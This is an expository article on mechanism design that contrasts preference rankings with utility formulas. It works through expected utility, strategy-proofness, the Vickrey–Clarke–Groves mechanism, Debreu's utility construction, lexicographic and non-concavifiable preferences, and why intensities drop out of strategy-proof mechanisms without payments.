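# Ordinal Preferences and Utility Formulas in Mechanism Design

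## What do a preference ranking, a utility function and an incentive constraint say?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies rules for turning people's reports into outcomes. Examples include auctions, elections and the procedures cities use to assign children to schools. Economists usually take the rules as fixed and work out how people will behave under them, but in mechanism design they start from the outcome they want and look for rules that produce it. This is hard because the rule must rely on what people choose to report, and people can sometimes get a result they prefer by reporting falsely.

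Some results in mechanism design use only the order in which each person ranks the possible outcomes. Others assume a formula for a person's utility, typically the value of what she gets minus what she pays, or depend on how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of result because economists write numerical utility functions even when they intend to use only the ranking.

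### Rankings and the numbers attached to them

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) introduce preferences through a questionnaire. For every pair of outcomes x and y, a person answers "I prefer x", "I prefer y" or "I find them equally desirable". A *preference*, or ranking, is a set of answers that is complete (every pair gets one) and transitive (anyone who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z). If R stands for someone's preference, "x R y" means "she finds x at least as good as y". The questionnaire doesn't allow the answer "I like x much better than y", and most economic theory doesn't use such answers.

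A consistent ranking is already an idealisation, though a milder one than the assumptions made about preferences over lotteries. Osborne and Rubinstein posted an online questionnaire with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages. Of roughly 1,300 responses by April 2018, only 15% contained no violations of transitivity. A quarter of the respondents contradicted themselves over three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same weekend with the details in a different order.

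A person's *indifference curve* through an outcome is the set of all outcomes she finds exactly as good as that one. The word "curve" comes from cases where outcomes are points in a plane. Goswami (2024), in *Optimal Strategy-proof Mechanisms on Single-crossing Domains*, studies a buyer who cares about her payment t and her probability q of getting an object. If she finds a 40% chance for a payment of 2 exactly as good as a 60% chance for a payment of 3, both points lie on one curve. The curve slopes upward, since only a better chance can make up for a higher payment. One can draw all her indifference curves without assigning utility numbers.

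A *utility representation* is a function u that assigns numbers to outcomes so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x R y. One always exists when there are finitely many outcomes. We can assign 1 to the worst outcome, 2 to the next worst, and so on, with equal numbers for ties. With infinitely many outcomes, there may be none. Many different utility functions can represent the same ranking. If someone prefers a to b and b to c, the utilities (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) both represent her ranking. The larger number for a in the second list doesn't mean that she likes a more strongly.

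An *increasing transformation*, a function f that always gives a larger output for a larger input, turns (3, 2, 1) into (100, 2, 1). Here f sends 1 to 1, 2 to 2 and 3 to 100. Any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same preference, because f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), which holds exactly when x R y. Economists call a property *ordinal* if every such transformation preserves it. "She likes a best" is ordinal, and so is the shape of an indifference curve. "She prefers a to b by as much as she prefers b to c" is not ordinal, because it is true of (3, 2, 1) and false of (100, 2, 1).

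Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal utility differences*, shows that an ordinal ranking settles some comparisons of utility differences, so the common summary that these differences are meaningless goes a little too far. If a is above b and b is above c, the gap from a to c is at least as large as the gap from a to b under every representation, because the first gap contains the second. The ranking does not settle comparisons between gaps that sit side by side, like a to b and b to c, or that partly overlap. Baccelli considers the 24 strict rankings of four outcomes a, b, c and d, counting a step down as positive and a step up as negative. In a third of them, whether the step from a to b is larger than the step from c to d depends on *cardinal information*, or intensity, which the ranking does not provide.

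### Lotteries and expected utility

The usual way to measure intensity of preference is to offer people gambles. A *lottery* assigns a probability to each of several prizes. Suppose a person prefers a to b and b to c, and can choose between b for certain and an even chance of a or c. Her ranking does not determine her choice, because she may think b nearly as good as a or hardly better than c.

*Expected utility* is the standard theory of such choices. A person attaches a number v(z) to each prize z, values a lottery at the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities, and picks the lottery with the higher average. If a is worth 1, c is worth 0 and b is worth 0.9, she takes b, since the gamble is worth only 0.5. If b is worth 0.1 she gambles. The two utility lists from before, once they serve as expected utilities, disagree in the same way:

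| Utilities of a, b and c | b for certain | Even chance of a or c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | Indifferent |
| 100, 2, 1 | 2 | 50.5 | The gamble |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | b |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | The gamble |

All four rows rank the prizes in the same order, but each row describes a different attitude to gambling over them.

So an arbitrary increasing transformation now does damage. The harmless ones are those that multiply every number by the same positive constant and add another constant to it. Textbooks write them a + bu with b positive; since a and b are already prizes here, k + mv will do. To see why they are harmless, look for the probability p at which the person is indifferent between b for certain and a lottery that gives her a with probability p and c otherwise. Osborne and Rubinstein derive it by setting the two expected utilities equal:

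$$p = \frac{v(b) - v(c)}{v(a) - v(c)}.$$

Neither k nor m affects p, because k cancels in each subtraction and m cancels in the division. Squaring the utilities changes p, even though it Keeps positive utilities in the same order. With utilities (3, 2, 1), p is 1/2, and with their squares (9, 4, 1), it is 3/8. Conversely, if two functions v and w both represent the same preference over lotteries by expected utility, then w = k + mv for some k and some positive m.

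Utility differences have meaning because the ratio of two of them is a probability, which one could in principle find by asking the person to choose between lotteries. The zero and the unit of the scale are still arbitrary, and can be set separately for each person. Nothing in Ann's choices shows that one unit of her utility is as large as one unit of Bob's. Adding up utilities across people therefore requires a further convention, such as giving everyone's best outcome 1 and worst outcome 0.

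Expected utility is also a fairly demanding assumption about people. It amounts to two conditions on their preferences over lotteries. *Continuity* requires that some probability p strictly between 0 and 1 solve the indifference problem above. *Independence* requires that if a person likes a prize at least as much as some lottery, then replacing that lottery with the prize inside a larger lottery never makes the larger lottery worse for her, whatever else it contains. With finitely many prizes, the two conditions hold exactly when her choices fit expected utility.

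Osborne and Rubinstein report 7,932 students' answers to two questions. The first offered a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and the second between an 80% chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. Each lottery in the first question is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of playing its counterpart in the second, so the independence axiom requires choosing the same prize both times. About 51% of the students did so. Another 44% chose the $4,000 lottery in the first question and the certain $3,000 in the second, a pattern known as the Allais paradox. Osborne and Rubinstein place themselves in that group. The utilities a designer tries to collect from such people may therefore not exist in the form the theory requires.

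### Mechanisms and truth-telling

A *mechanism* is a rule that maps participants' reports to an outcome, which may include payments or a lottery. The designer needs these reports because preferences are *private information*. Each participant knows her own preferences, but the designer knows only the set of preferences a participant might have, called the *domain*.

Goswami writes the incentive constraint for a single buyer without any numbers. Let R be her true preference, R′ any other preference in the domain, and F the mechanism, so that F(R) is the outcome when she reports R. The constraint is that F(R) R F(R′). In words, the outcome from a true report must be at least as good, by her true preference, as the outcome from any other report. With several participants, write $R_i$ for the true preference of participant i and $R_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone else. A mechanism is *strategy-proof*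 if

$$F(R_i, R_{-i})\;\; R_i\;\; F(R_i', R_{-i})$$

for every participant, every true preference, every false report and every combination of reports from the others. No participant can ever get a better outcome by misreporting, so she has no need to guess what anyone else will do. When F picks definite outcomes, the condition is ordinal through and through. One may put utilities on both sides and write ≥ between them, but if the inequality holds for one representation of $R_i$ it holds for all.

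*Bayesian incentive compatibility* is a weaker requirement. Truth-telling only has to be best on average, given a participant's beliefs about the others and assuming they tell the truth. *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules* (Majumdar and Sen, 2004) presents its version as a relaxation of strategy-proofness for voting.

Bayesian incentive compatibility requires truth-telling to be best on average, so it depends on how strongly a participant prefers one outcome to another. Suppose the person who ranks a above b above c gets b if she tells the truth. If she lies, she gets a or c, depending on another participant's report, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The rule is not strategy-proof, since in one of the two cases the lie gets her a. Whether it is Bayesian incentive compatible depends on her utility for b. If her utility is 1 for a and 0 for c, she tells the truth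 when b is worth 0.9 to her but lies when it is worth 0.1. To avoid this dependence, the "ordinally" condition in Majumdar and Sen's title requires truth-telling to be best on average for every set of utility numbers that fits the voter's ranking.

### Incentives, goals and reports

A mechanism design problem can be ordinal or cardinal in three separate respects: what the incentive constraint requires, what the designer wants to maximise, and what the participants have to report. The answer for one does not determine the answers for the others. Writers on the subject often call a whole problem "ordinal" or "cardinal", which conflates the three.

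An example from Osborne and Rubinstein helps to distinguish a preference ranking, a utility function and an incentive constraint. Five neighbours must decide whether to carry out a project. One would pay up to 5 to have it, and each of the other four would pay up to 1 to stop it, so the valuations are 5, −1, −1, −1 and −1. Majority rule is strategy-proof because only the sign of a report counts, and reporting the wrong sign can only help the side one opposes. But it ignores the size of the valuations, so the project fails even though they add up to +1.

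A designer who cares about that total might carry out the project whenever the reported valuations sum to more than zero. The reports are then numbers and the goal is cardinal, but people can gain by misreporting. If the supporter's valuation were 3, the true total would be −1 and the project should not go ahead, but she could get it approved by reporting 5. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism removes this incentive by requiring anyone whose report changes the decision to pay the net loss that the change causes the others, as measured by the others' reports. Here the payment is 4. A supporter with a valuation of 5 is happy to pay it, but one with a valuation of 3 has no reason to exaggerate, because she would pay 4 for something worth 3 to her.

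A valuation of 5 means that the neighbour is indifferent between no project at no charge and the project at a charge of 5. This is an ordinal fact about her preferences, provided that she is ranking pairs of a decision and a payment. The valuation looks like a cardinal measure of intensity only if one considers the project alone. The incentive constraint for the mechanism with payments is also ordinal, because it compares such pairs, although the proof that the mechanism satisfies it relies on the formula "value minus payment".

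The designer still chooses the goal, whatever the incentives are. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine two rich people who value a project at 100 each and 99 poor people whom it hurts badly, but who could pay only 1 each to prevent it. The valuations sum to +101, so the project goes ahead, and under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism the rich pay nothing. One can accept everything about the incentives and still reject the sum of valuations as a measure of what is good for the group.

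Whether a mechanism collects rankings or utilities also matters. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) gives an example with three types of goods in which 1% of the participants have utilities (1, ε, 0) and the other 99% have (1, 1 − ε, 0), where ε is a small positive number. Everyone ranks the goods the same way, but the second good is nearly worthless to the small group and almost as good as the first to the large group. A mechanism that collects only rankings cannot tell the groups apart. One that collects utilities and sets prices for probabilities of getting each good can steer the small group towards the first good and the large group towards the second. However, participants must then judge how much better one good is than another, which is harder than ranking them. *Efficient Random Assignment with Cardinal and Ordinal Preferences* (Fisher, 2018) separates what participants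 report from what they know. In its model, participants may know only their rankings or also how strong their preferences are, and the mechanism may collect either kind of report.

A designer's goal may depend on information that participants don't report. *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences* (2013) considers a designer who wants high total welfare but receives only rankings, and so must first decide how to measure welfare.

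In other settings, the incentive constraint prevents a rule from achieving a cardinal goal. In the voting model of *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022), Pareto efficiency (no other rule would make some voters better off without making others worse off) requires the outcome to respond to how much voters care, but Bayesian incentive compatibility prevents this. Two utility functions can differ in strength but rank every lottery alike. If reporting one of them led to a better lottery than reporting the other, voters of both kinds would report that one, and one kind would be lying.

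*On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences* (Carroll, 2018) gives an example of the opposite mismatch, which is perhaps less expected. A designer's goal depends only on a single participant's ranking, but the designer cannot reach it by asking for that ranking. The designer wants people with one ranking to get the first of two lotteries and people with another ranking to get the second, and will accept either lottery for people with a third ranking. Letting the participant pick a lottery achieves this. A designer who asks for the ranking instead must fix one lottery in advance for everyone with the third ranking, and some of those people will misreport to get the other lottery because they prefer it.

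## Why can a preference have a utility function but no convenient formula?

When a payment can be any amount of money, numbering the outcomes from worst to best no longer works, because no outcome is the "next worst". In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that a utility function still exists under mild conditions. But the function in his proof is impractical to calculate with, and the convenient formulas in economics papers usually come from extra assumptions about people.

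### Debreu's construction

Besides completeness and transitivity, the theorem requires *continuity*, which means that if x is better than y, then outcomes close enough to x are better than outcomes close enough to y. The set of outcomes must also be *connected* (all in one piece) and *separable* (some list of outcomes z₁, z₂, z₃, … comes arbitrarily close to every outcome). Bundles of a payment and a probability form such a set, and the list can consist of all bundles whose two coordinates are fractions. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021) states roughly that every continuous preference on such a set has a continuous utility function.

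The first step of the proof is to show that whenever x is better than y, some outcome on the list lies strictly between them. Every outcome is either better than y or worse than x, or both, since anything no better than y is worse than x. By continuity, the group of outcomes better than y and the group worse than x are both open, meaning that each outcome's near neighbours are in the group too. A connected set can't split into two open groups without overlap, so some outcomes are both better than y and worse than x. The list has members close to every outcome, so at least one of them lies in this open overlap.

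The outcomes on the list now serve as reference points. Give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and score each outcome by the total weight of the reference outcomes it beats:

$$u(x)=\sum_{n:\;x\,\succ\, z_n} 2^{-n},$$

where $x \succ z_n$ means that x is strictly better than $z_n$. If x is better than y, then x beats every reference outcome that y beats and at least one more, so its score is higher. If the person is indifferent between them, they beat the same reference outcomes and score the same. So u is a utility function.

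The utility function built from a list of reference outcomes is strange, even where a simple alternative is available. Suppose someone can have any amount of coffee between 0 and 1 kilogram and always wants more. The obvious utility function is the amount itself. The construction instead uses a list of reference amounts, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on, gives them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and scores each amount by adding the weights of the fractions it exceeds. An amount of 0.7 exceeds the first four fractions but not 3/4, and with the smaller weights further down the list it scores about 0.966. An amount of 0.6 scores about 0.837 and an amount of 0.8 about 0.998. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore adds 0.129, while going from 0.7 to 0.8 adds only 0.032. The gaps differ because 2/3 comes early in the list, not because of the person's taste for coffee, and a different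 list would give different gaps.

The function also jumps, for instance by 1/8 as the amount passes 2/3. To make it continuous, one has to rescale its values so that the holes disappear and the order stays the same. One can't just delete the jumps, because the function consists of nothing else. Debreu's 1954 proof had a gap, which he repaired in 1964 with a result on such rescalings that economists now call the Gap Theorem. Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, proved the continuity part using only the order of the real numbers. Varma also states that, in general, a preference has a utility function exactly when some countable set of outcomes separates the rest in the way the reference outcomes do here.

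Finding u(x) to within 0.001 requires knowing which of the first ten reference outcomes x ranks above. The construction therefore works only for someone who already knows the ranking, and it can't replace that knowledge as "value minus payment" can. This doesn't matter for an existence proof.

### Lexicographic preferences

A buyer might care first about her chance of getting an object and consider the payment only to break ties. She would pay any price for the slightest improvement in her chance. Economists call such preferences *lexicographic* because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter, then by the second. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it, not even a discontinuous one.

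To see why, suppose that U did represent it, and write a bundle as (payment, chance). For each chance q, she prefers paying 0 to paying 1, so U(0, q) is greater than U(1, q), and there is an interval between them. If q′ is a higher chance than q, she prefers even (1, q′) to (0, q), so the whole interval for q′ lies above the interval for q. Each chance between 0 and 1 therefore has its own interval, which contains a fraction that no other interval contains. Since we can list all the fractions, we could also list all the numbers between 0 and 1. Cantor proved that this is impossible, so U can't exist.

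An agent who compares chances first and uses payments only to break ties has preferences that violate continuity. She prefers paying 1 for any chance above 0.5 to paying nothing for a chance of exactly 0.5, but if both chances are 0.5, she prefers paying nothing. This problem disappears when outcomes are coarser. If chances come in whole percentage points and payments in whole dollars from 0 to 99, then 100 times the percentage minus the payment is a utility function for her preferences.

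Mandler shows that one can describe any preference as a lexicographic ordering of yes/no criteria. If the criteria form a single sequence, one can turn the answers into a number by adding 1/3 for a yes to the first, 1/9 for a yes to the second, 1/27 for the third and so on. A yes then counts for more than all later answers combined. The lexicographic buyer, however, needs infinitely many criteria about her chance ("is it above r?" for each fraction r) before the first criterion about the payment. Whatever positive weight the payment criterion gets, some of the chance criteria must get less, although she cares more about them.

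### Equivalent amounts and measured sets

Other constructions give numbers that are easier to interpret. Alcantud and Mehta, in *Constructive Utility Functions on Banach spaces*, describe one that the statistician Herman Wold published in 1943–44. Suppose a person always likes more of each good, and take a bundle of three apples and seven pears. She finds exactly one balanced bundle, with m apples and m pears, just as good, and m is between three and seven. Wold measured the utility of the original bundle by the distance from the origin to this balanced one, which ranks bundles in the same way as m. An amount of a single good, such as money, also works as the measure if each outcome is exactly as good as some amount of it. This fails for the lexicographic buyer, because no amount of money makes up for a worse chance.

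A variant due to Arrow and Hahn measures the distance from a fixed point to the set of outcomes at least as good as x. Alcantud and Mehta call functions like these constructive, in contrast to Debreu's, and count their explicit formulas as an advantage. But the formulas are written in terms of the indifference curve, so anyone using them still has to find that curve.

Another approach is to define the utility of x as the share of all possible outcomes that the person finds no better than x. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, call this the *canonical representation*. The share depends on the chosen measure, such as length on a line or area in a plane. The measure must not put positive weight on any single outcome, and indifference curves must have measure zero.

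Echenique and Núñez remark that Debreu's original construction does essentially the same thing. The weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on also define a measure, but it puts all its weight on the reference outcomes, which causes the jumps. Length and area avoid the jumps because they spread the weight out.

Echenique and Núñez want the canonical representation so that they can compare two people, which a ranking alone doesn't allow. In their example, Julius Caesar and his co-consul Bibulus must agree on a policy x between 0 and 1, and Caesar prefers lower values while Bibulus prefers higher ones. If Caesar's utility is written as 1 − x and Bibulus's as √x, the policy that makes the worse-off consul as well off as possible is about 0.38. But √x is an arbitrary choice, since x represents the same ranking. The canonical representation gives 1 − x for Caesar and x for Bibulus, which makes the compromise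 0.5.

However, this introduces a new arbitrary choice, the measure, which affects the result. If the policies from 0 to x had size x² instead of x, the compromise would move to about 0.71. But both consuls face the same measure, and it doesn't depend on anything they report. Echenique and Núñez also give a mechanism that reaches the compromise without collecting utilities. Caesar offers a set of policies. Bibulus either picks one of them or answers with another set at least as large, from which Caesar must choose. If both look ahead correctly, they end up at the compromise.

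### A buyer whose utility solves an equation

The equivalent-amount method works well for a buyer who faces bundles (t, q) of a payment and a chance of getting an object, the setting of Goswami (2024), in *Strategy-proof Selling*. Suppose she is indifferent between (t, q) and paying c for nothing, where c solves

$$c+\frac{q}{1+e^{c}}=t.$$

The fraction is the extra amount she would pay for a chance q when she has already lost c. She would pay 0.5 for the object if she has lost nothing, but only about 0.27 if she has lost 1. So the poorer she is, the less she is willing to pay, which is reasonable for a buyer.

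The equation has exactly one solution for every bundle. The left side has the derivative

$$1-\frac{q\,e^{c}}{(1+e^{c})^{2}}.$$

The ratio $e^{c}/(1+e^{c})^{2}$ is never more than 1/4, and q is at most 1, so the derivative is at least 3/4. The left side therefore increases with c, from arbitrarily low values to arbitrarily high ones, and equals t at exactly one value of c. (For a good enough bundle, c is negative, meaning she would have to receive money to be as well off without it.) A higher t raises c and a higher q lowers it. Since she prefers a lower equivalent payment, −c is a utility function representing a well-behaved, continuous preference.

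Solving for c is another matter. It occurs both on its own and inside an exponential, and the usual algebra doesn't separate the two. But c always lies between t − q and t, so one can find it by trial. For the bundle (1, 1), the value c = 0.5 makes the left side 0.878, which is too low, and c = 0.75 makes it 1.071, which is too high. After ten halvings of the interval from 0 to 1, the error is below 0.001. The table also includes the canonical utility, taking all bundles with payments from 0 to 2 and measuring them by area:

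| Bundle (payment, chance) | Equivalent payment c | Utility −c | Share of bundles no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.659 | −0.659 | 0.585 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.626 | −0.626 | 0.600 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0.656 |

She prefers the half chance at 0.8 to the certain object at 1, and would rather pay 0.5 for nothing than take either. Ranking the first two bundles doesn't require solving the equation. Putting c = 0.64 into the left side gives 0.985 for the certain object, which is below its payment of 1, so its c is higher than 0.64. For the half chance it gives 0.813, which is above 0.8, so its c is lower than 0.64.

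The failure of the usual algebra isn't a proof that no combination of familiar functions gives c. And with a less familiar function one can write the answer down. *On the generalization of the Lambert W function* (2014) defines the r-Lambert function $W_r$ as the inverse of $xe^{x}+rx$. Substituting x = c − t into the buyer's equation and rearranging gives

$$c=t+W_r\!\left(-q\,e^{-t}\right),\qquad r=e^{-t}.$$

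A computer evaluates $W_r$ in this expression by much the same kind of trial and error that finds c directly. Computers approximate logarithms too, so whether the buyer's utility "has a formula" depends partly on which functions mathematicians have named.

### Implicit utility in the literature

Economists have long worked with utilities that they define through an equation. In 1975 Giora Hanoch proposed *implicit additivity* for models of production and demand. The utility u of a bundle with quantities $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is the number that solves

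$$\sum_i f_i(x_i,u)=1.$$

For a fixed u, the contributions of the goods add up. But the functions $f_i$ may change with u, so the trade-offs between goods can differ between a rich consumer and a poor one in ways that an ordinary sum does not allow. The buyer's equation is of the same type because, for a fixed c, it has one term in t and one in q.

Eddie Dekel did something similar for lotteries in 1986. The people in Dekel's theory satisfy *betweenness*: if they are indifferent between two lotteries, they are also indifferent between either of these and any mixture of the two. This is weaker than the independence condition of expected utility, which many people violate. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, restate Dekel's result for money prizes. The value of a lottery p is the one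 number V(p) between 0 and 1 that solves

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[k(x,V(p))\big]=V(p),$$

where x is the prize and $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average under the lottery. If k didn't depend on its second argument, this would be expected utility. Because it does, the person in effect uses a different utility function for prizes at each level of overall satisfaction.

The best-known case is Faruk Gul's 1991 model of disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to prizes that fall short of the value of the lottery itself. Suppose someone faces equal chances of $0, $40 and $100, counts only half of any amount by which a prize exceeds the lottery's value, and is otherwise neutral towards risk. The lottery is worth $35 to her, because at that value the prizes count as $0, $37.50 and $67.50, which average $35. Calculating this value requires knowing whether the $40 prize is disappointing, which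 depends on the value itself. Treating the prize as disappointing gives a value of $36, but $40 is more than that, so the prize would not be disappointing.

For almost three decades economists had only this circular definition. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues found an explicit one made of the same ingredients. For each possible reference level z, adjust the prizes as if z were the lottery's value, and work out which sure amount is as good as the lottery under that adjustment. Then take the smallest of these sure amounts:

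$$V(p)=\min_{z}\;k_z^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_p[k_z]\big),$$

where $k_z$ is the adjustment for reference level z. In the example, reference levels of $0, $20, $35, $60 and $100 give sure amounts of $46.67, $40, $35, $40 and $46.67. The smallest is $35, as before. For people who put extra weight on pleasant surprises instead, one takes the largest.

The explicit version is useful because the preferences in Gul's model have kinks, where the standard methods of calculus don't work. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use the minimum to show that whatever a disappointment-averse person chooses from a convex and compact set of options, some more risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would choose too. In a standard portfolio problem, for example, the disappointment-averse person puts less money in the risky asset than an expected-utility maximiser with the same utility for money. Their method provides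 a formula only for betweenness preferences that also satisfy a condition on how people treat sure prizes, or its reverse. Disappointment-averse people ranked lotteries the same way before and after the formula appeared in 2020.

### Convex preferences without a concave utility

Sometimes one can prove that no utility function of a certain convenient type exists. A preference is *convex* if, whenever x is at least as good as y, any mixture of the two is also at least as good as y. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) lists several equivalent versions, including that the outcomes at least as good as any given one form a convex set, which is a set without dents or holes. This is an ordinal property. A function is *concave* if its graph never dips below the straight line between two of its points. Concavity isn't ordinal, because for a single good √x is concave and x² is not, although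 they rank all amounts the same way.

Concave functions are easier to maximise numerically, so it would be useful if every convex preference had a concave utility function. Some do not, and Yakar Kannai studied which ones do in a 1977 paper. *A Pedagogical Example of Non-concavifiable Preferences* (Schummer 1998) explains an example of the kind that Kannai gave. The bundles lie in a four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The indifference curves are straight lines that, if extended, would all meet at (0, 2), outside the region. Bundles on lines further to the right are preferred.

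Suppose a concave function u represented this preference. We can normalize u to be 0 on the left edge and 1 at (1, 1). Let s be its rightward slope at (0, 1).

- Moving right from (0, 1) to (1, 1) raises u by 1 over a distance of 1. A concave function is steepest at the start of such a move, so s is at least 1.
- The point (1/2, 1/2) is halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its utility is at least 1/2. It lies on the same indifference line as (1/3, 1). So u rises by at least 1/2 over the first third of the move, and s is at least 3/2.
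- The point (1/6, 1/2) is halfway between (0, 0) and (1/3, 1), so its utility is at least 1/4. It lies on the same line as (1/9, 1), which makes s at least 9/4. (Schummer uses the point (1/4, 1/4) here, but that gives only 7/4.)

Each further round multiplies the bound by 3/2, so no finite slope is steep enough. The same reasoning applies at points inside the region, where a concave function must have finite slopes, so u can't exist. This happens because the indifference lines get closer together towards the top. The same gain in utility has to fit into a shorter distance there, but a concave function must be equally steep all along a straight indifference line.

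The buyer with the exponential equation has this problem too. When c is fixed, t rises at a constant rate with q, so her indifference curves are straight lines and her preference is convex. But the lines aren't parallel, since those for c = 0 and c = 1 are 1 apart at q = 0 and only about 0.77 apart at q = 1. So although −c represents her preference, neither −c nor any increasing transformation of it is concave.

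Connell and Rasmusen trace the general question to Werner Fenchel in 1953 and answer it completely for continuous functions, with simpler tests for twice-differentiable ones. The obstacle lies partly in the number system. Kannai (1992), in *Non-standard concave utility functions*, showed that every reasonable preference of this kind has a concave utility function if the function's values may come from an extension of the real numbers that includes infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. The obstacle may also be hard to detect in data. Quah and Tang find that if a convex preference that always values better information fits finitely many observed choices between sources of information, then one with a concave utility function fits them too.

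### What an assumed formula excludes

The buyer's ranking of bundles is equally definite whether we describe it by an equation, a table of solutions or $W_r$, and the choice of description doesn't affect whether a mechanism is strategy-proof for her. Assuming a particular formula, however, restricts the preferences buyers can have. A designer who writes utility as "value minus payment" excludes this buyer from the domain, because that formula makes willingness to pay the same at every level of wealth, and hers falls from 0.5 to 0.27.

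A theorist can also restrict a domain without writing a formula. The single-crossing property requires the indifference curves of two different people in the domain to meet at most once. As Goswami points out, this property concerns only the curves, so it doesn't depend on how the preferences are represented. A theorist can therefore work directly with preferences drawn curve by curve. When the formula comes first, it helps to know which ordinal condition it represents.

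For *additive* formulas, Debreu answered this in 1960. A utility function is additive if it is a sum with one term for each component of the outcome:

$$U(x_1,\dots,x_n)=u_1(x_1)+\dots+u_n(x_n).$$

The ordinal condition is *independence*. For any group of components, the person's ranking of what is in the group must not depend on the levels at which the other components are held fixed. An additive formula requires this because the fixed terms are the same on both sides of every comparison and cancel. Debreu proved the converse, which *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022) states for outcomes that are lists of numbers: if a continuous preference satisfies independence and at least three components matter to the person, then it has a continuous additive utility function. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) generalised Debreu's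 theorem.

Independence is a substantial restriction. Consider an airline that bids for airport slots and wants to fly from Paris to Rome. It prefers an early-morning slot in Paris to an afternoon one if it holds a late-morning slot in Rome, but prefers the afternoon slot if its Rome slot is in the evening. No additive formula can represent these preferences.

With only two components, independence doesn't guarantee an additive formula, because it requires little more than that the person always prefers, say, lower payments and higher chances. Debreu (1983), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, gets the missing condition from geometry. The vertical lines, horizontal lines and indifference curves form three families in a plane. An additive formula exists if one can stretch the plane so that each family becomes a set of parallel straight lines. This requires certain hexagons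 made of the lines and curves to close up.

Suppose a buyer with an additive utility function is indifferent between (t₁, q₂) and (t₂, q₁), and also between (t₂, q₃) and (t₃, q₂). Adding the equations for these two indifferences cancels the terms for t₂ and q₂, so she must also be indifferent between (t₁, q₃) and (t₃, q₁).

The buyer with the exponential equation narrowly fails this test. For chances of 0, 0.5 and 1, with t₂ equal to 0.5, her equation makes t₁ equal to 0.6888 and t₃ equal to 0.25. If an additive formula represented her preference, she would be indifferent between getting the object for certain at 0.6888 and paying 0.25 for nothing. But the most she would pay for the certain object, rather than pay 0.25 for nothing, is 0.6878. An additive formula therefore can't represent her preference, though it might fit her choices in this range very closely.

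An additive formula is more tightly determined than an ordinary utility function. By Debreu's theorem, only its zero and unit are arbitrary, as with expected utility, but no lotteries are needed. This uniqueness holds only among additive formulas. The function $e^{U}$ ranks all outcomes exactly as U does, but it is a product rather than a sum. Differences in U measure how one component trades off against another, and treating them as a measure of how strongly the person feels would require a further assumption.

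## What can rankings alone prove about truthful reporting when outcomes are certain?

If a mechanism without payments or lotteries is strategy-proof and nobody has ties in her ranking, the outcome can depend only on how people rank the options, not on how strongly they feel. If a committee used such a mechanism and asked its members to score the options out of 100, for example, the scores could affect the outcome only through the rankings they imply.

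### Why intensities drop out

Suppose Ann's utility function may be u or v, and both rank the outcomes in the same strict order. With everyone else's reports fixed, let x be the outcome when she reports u and y the outcome when she reports v. If u is her true utility function, strategy-proofness requires x to be at least as good for her as y. If v is, it requires y to be at least as good as x. Both comparisons use the same ranking, which has no ties, so x and y must be the same outcome. The outcome also stays the same when several people change their reports without changing their strict rankings, because the argument applies to each person's change in turn.

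The two utility functions must rank all the mechanism's possible outcomes, including payments, in the same order. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism can treat neighbours with valuations of 5 and 3 differently because they rank combinations of a decision and a payment differently. When outcomes are lotteries, the argument doesn't by itself justify asking only for rankings of prizes, because the two functions must also rank the lotteries in the same order.

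The argument also fails when Ann's ranking has ties, since x and y can then be different outcomes that she finds equally good. For example, suppose a rule always picks one of Ann's favourite outcomes. When b and c tie for first, it picks b if she scores them at least 50 points above her next choice, and c otherwise. She can't gain by lying, but the outcome depends on how strong her preferences are, and Bob may strongly prefer one of the two.

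Ties of this kind are unavoidable when people divide goods and each cares only about her own share. Suppose Ann always picks first, and her scores determine whether Bob or Carol picks next. Nobody can gain by lying here either. Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024), in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, exclude such rules by requiring mechanisms to be *non-bossy*, meaning that nobody can change what others get without changing her own share. They prove the result for non-bossy mechanisms and strict rankings of bundles by the same two comparisons, which show that Ann's own bundle stays the same. Non-bossiness then implies that everyone else's does too.

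### Monotonicity

By the same reasoning, the outcome stays the same when one person's ranking changes, as long as everything she ranked below that outcome remains below it. Suppose the mechanism picks x under Ann's old ranking and y under her new one. By her old ranking, x must be at least as good as y, or she would have reported the new ranking instead. Then x is also at least as good as y by her new ranking, because whatever was below x is still below it. But y must also be at least as good as x by her new ranking, or she would report the old one, so x and y are the same outcome.

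Economists call this property *monotonicity*. If an outcome wins and people's rankings then change, it still wins as long as no other outcome overtakes it in anyone's ranking. The other outcomes may change places among themselves.

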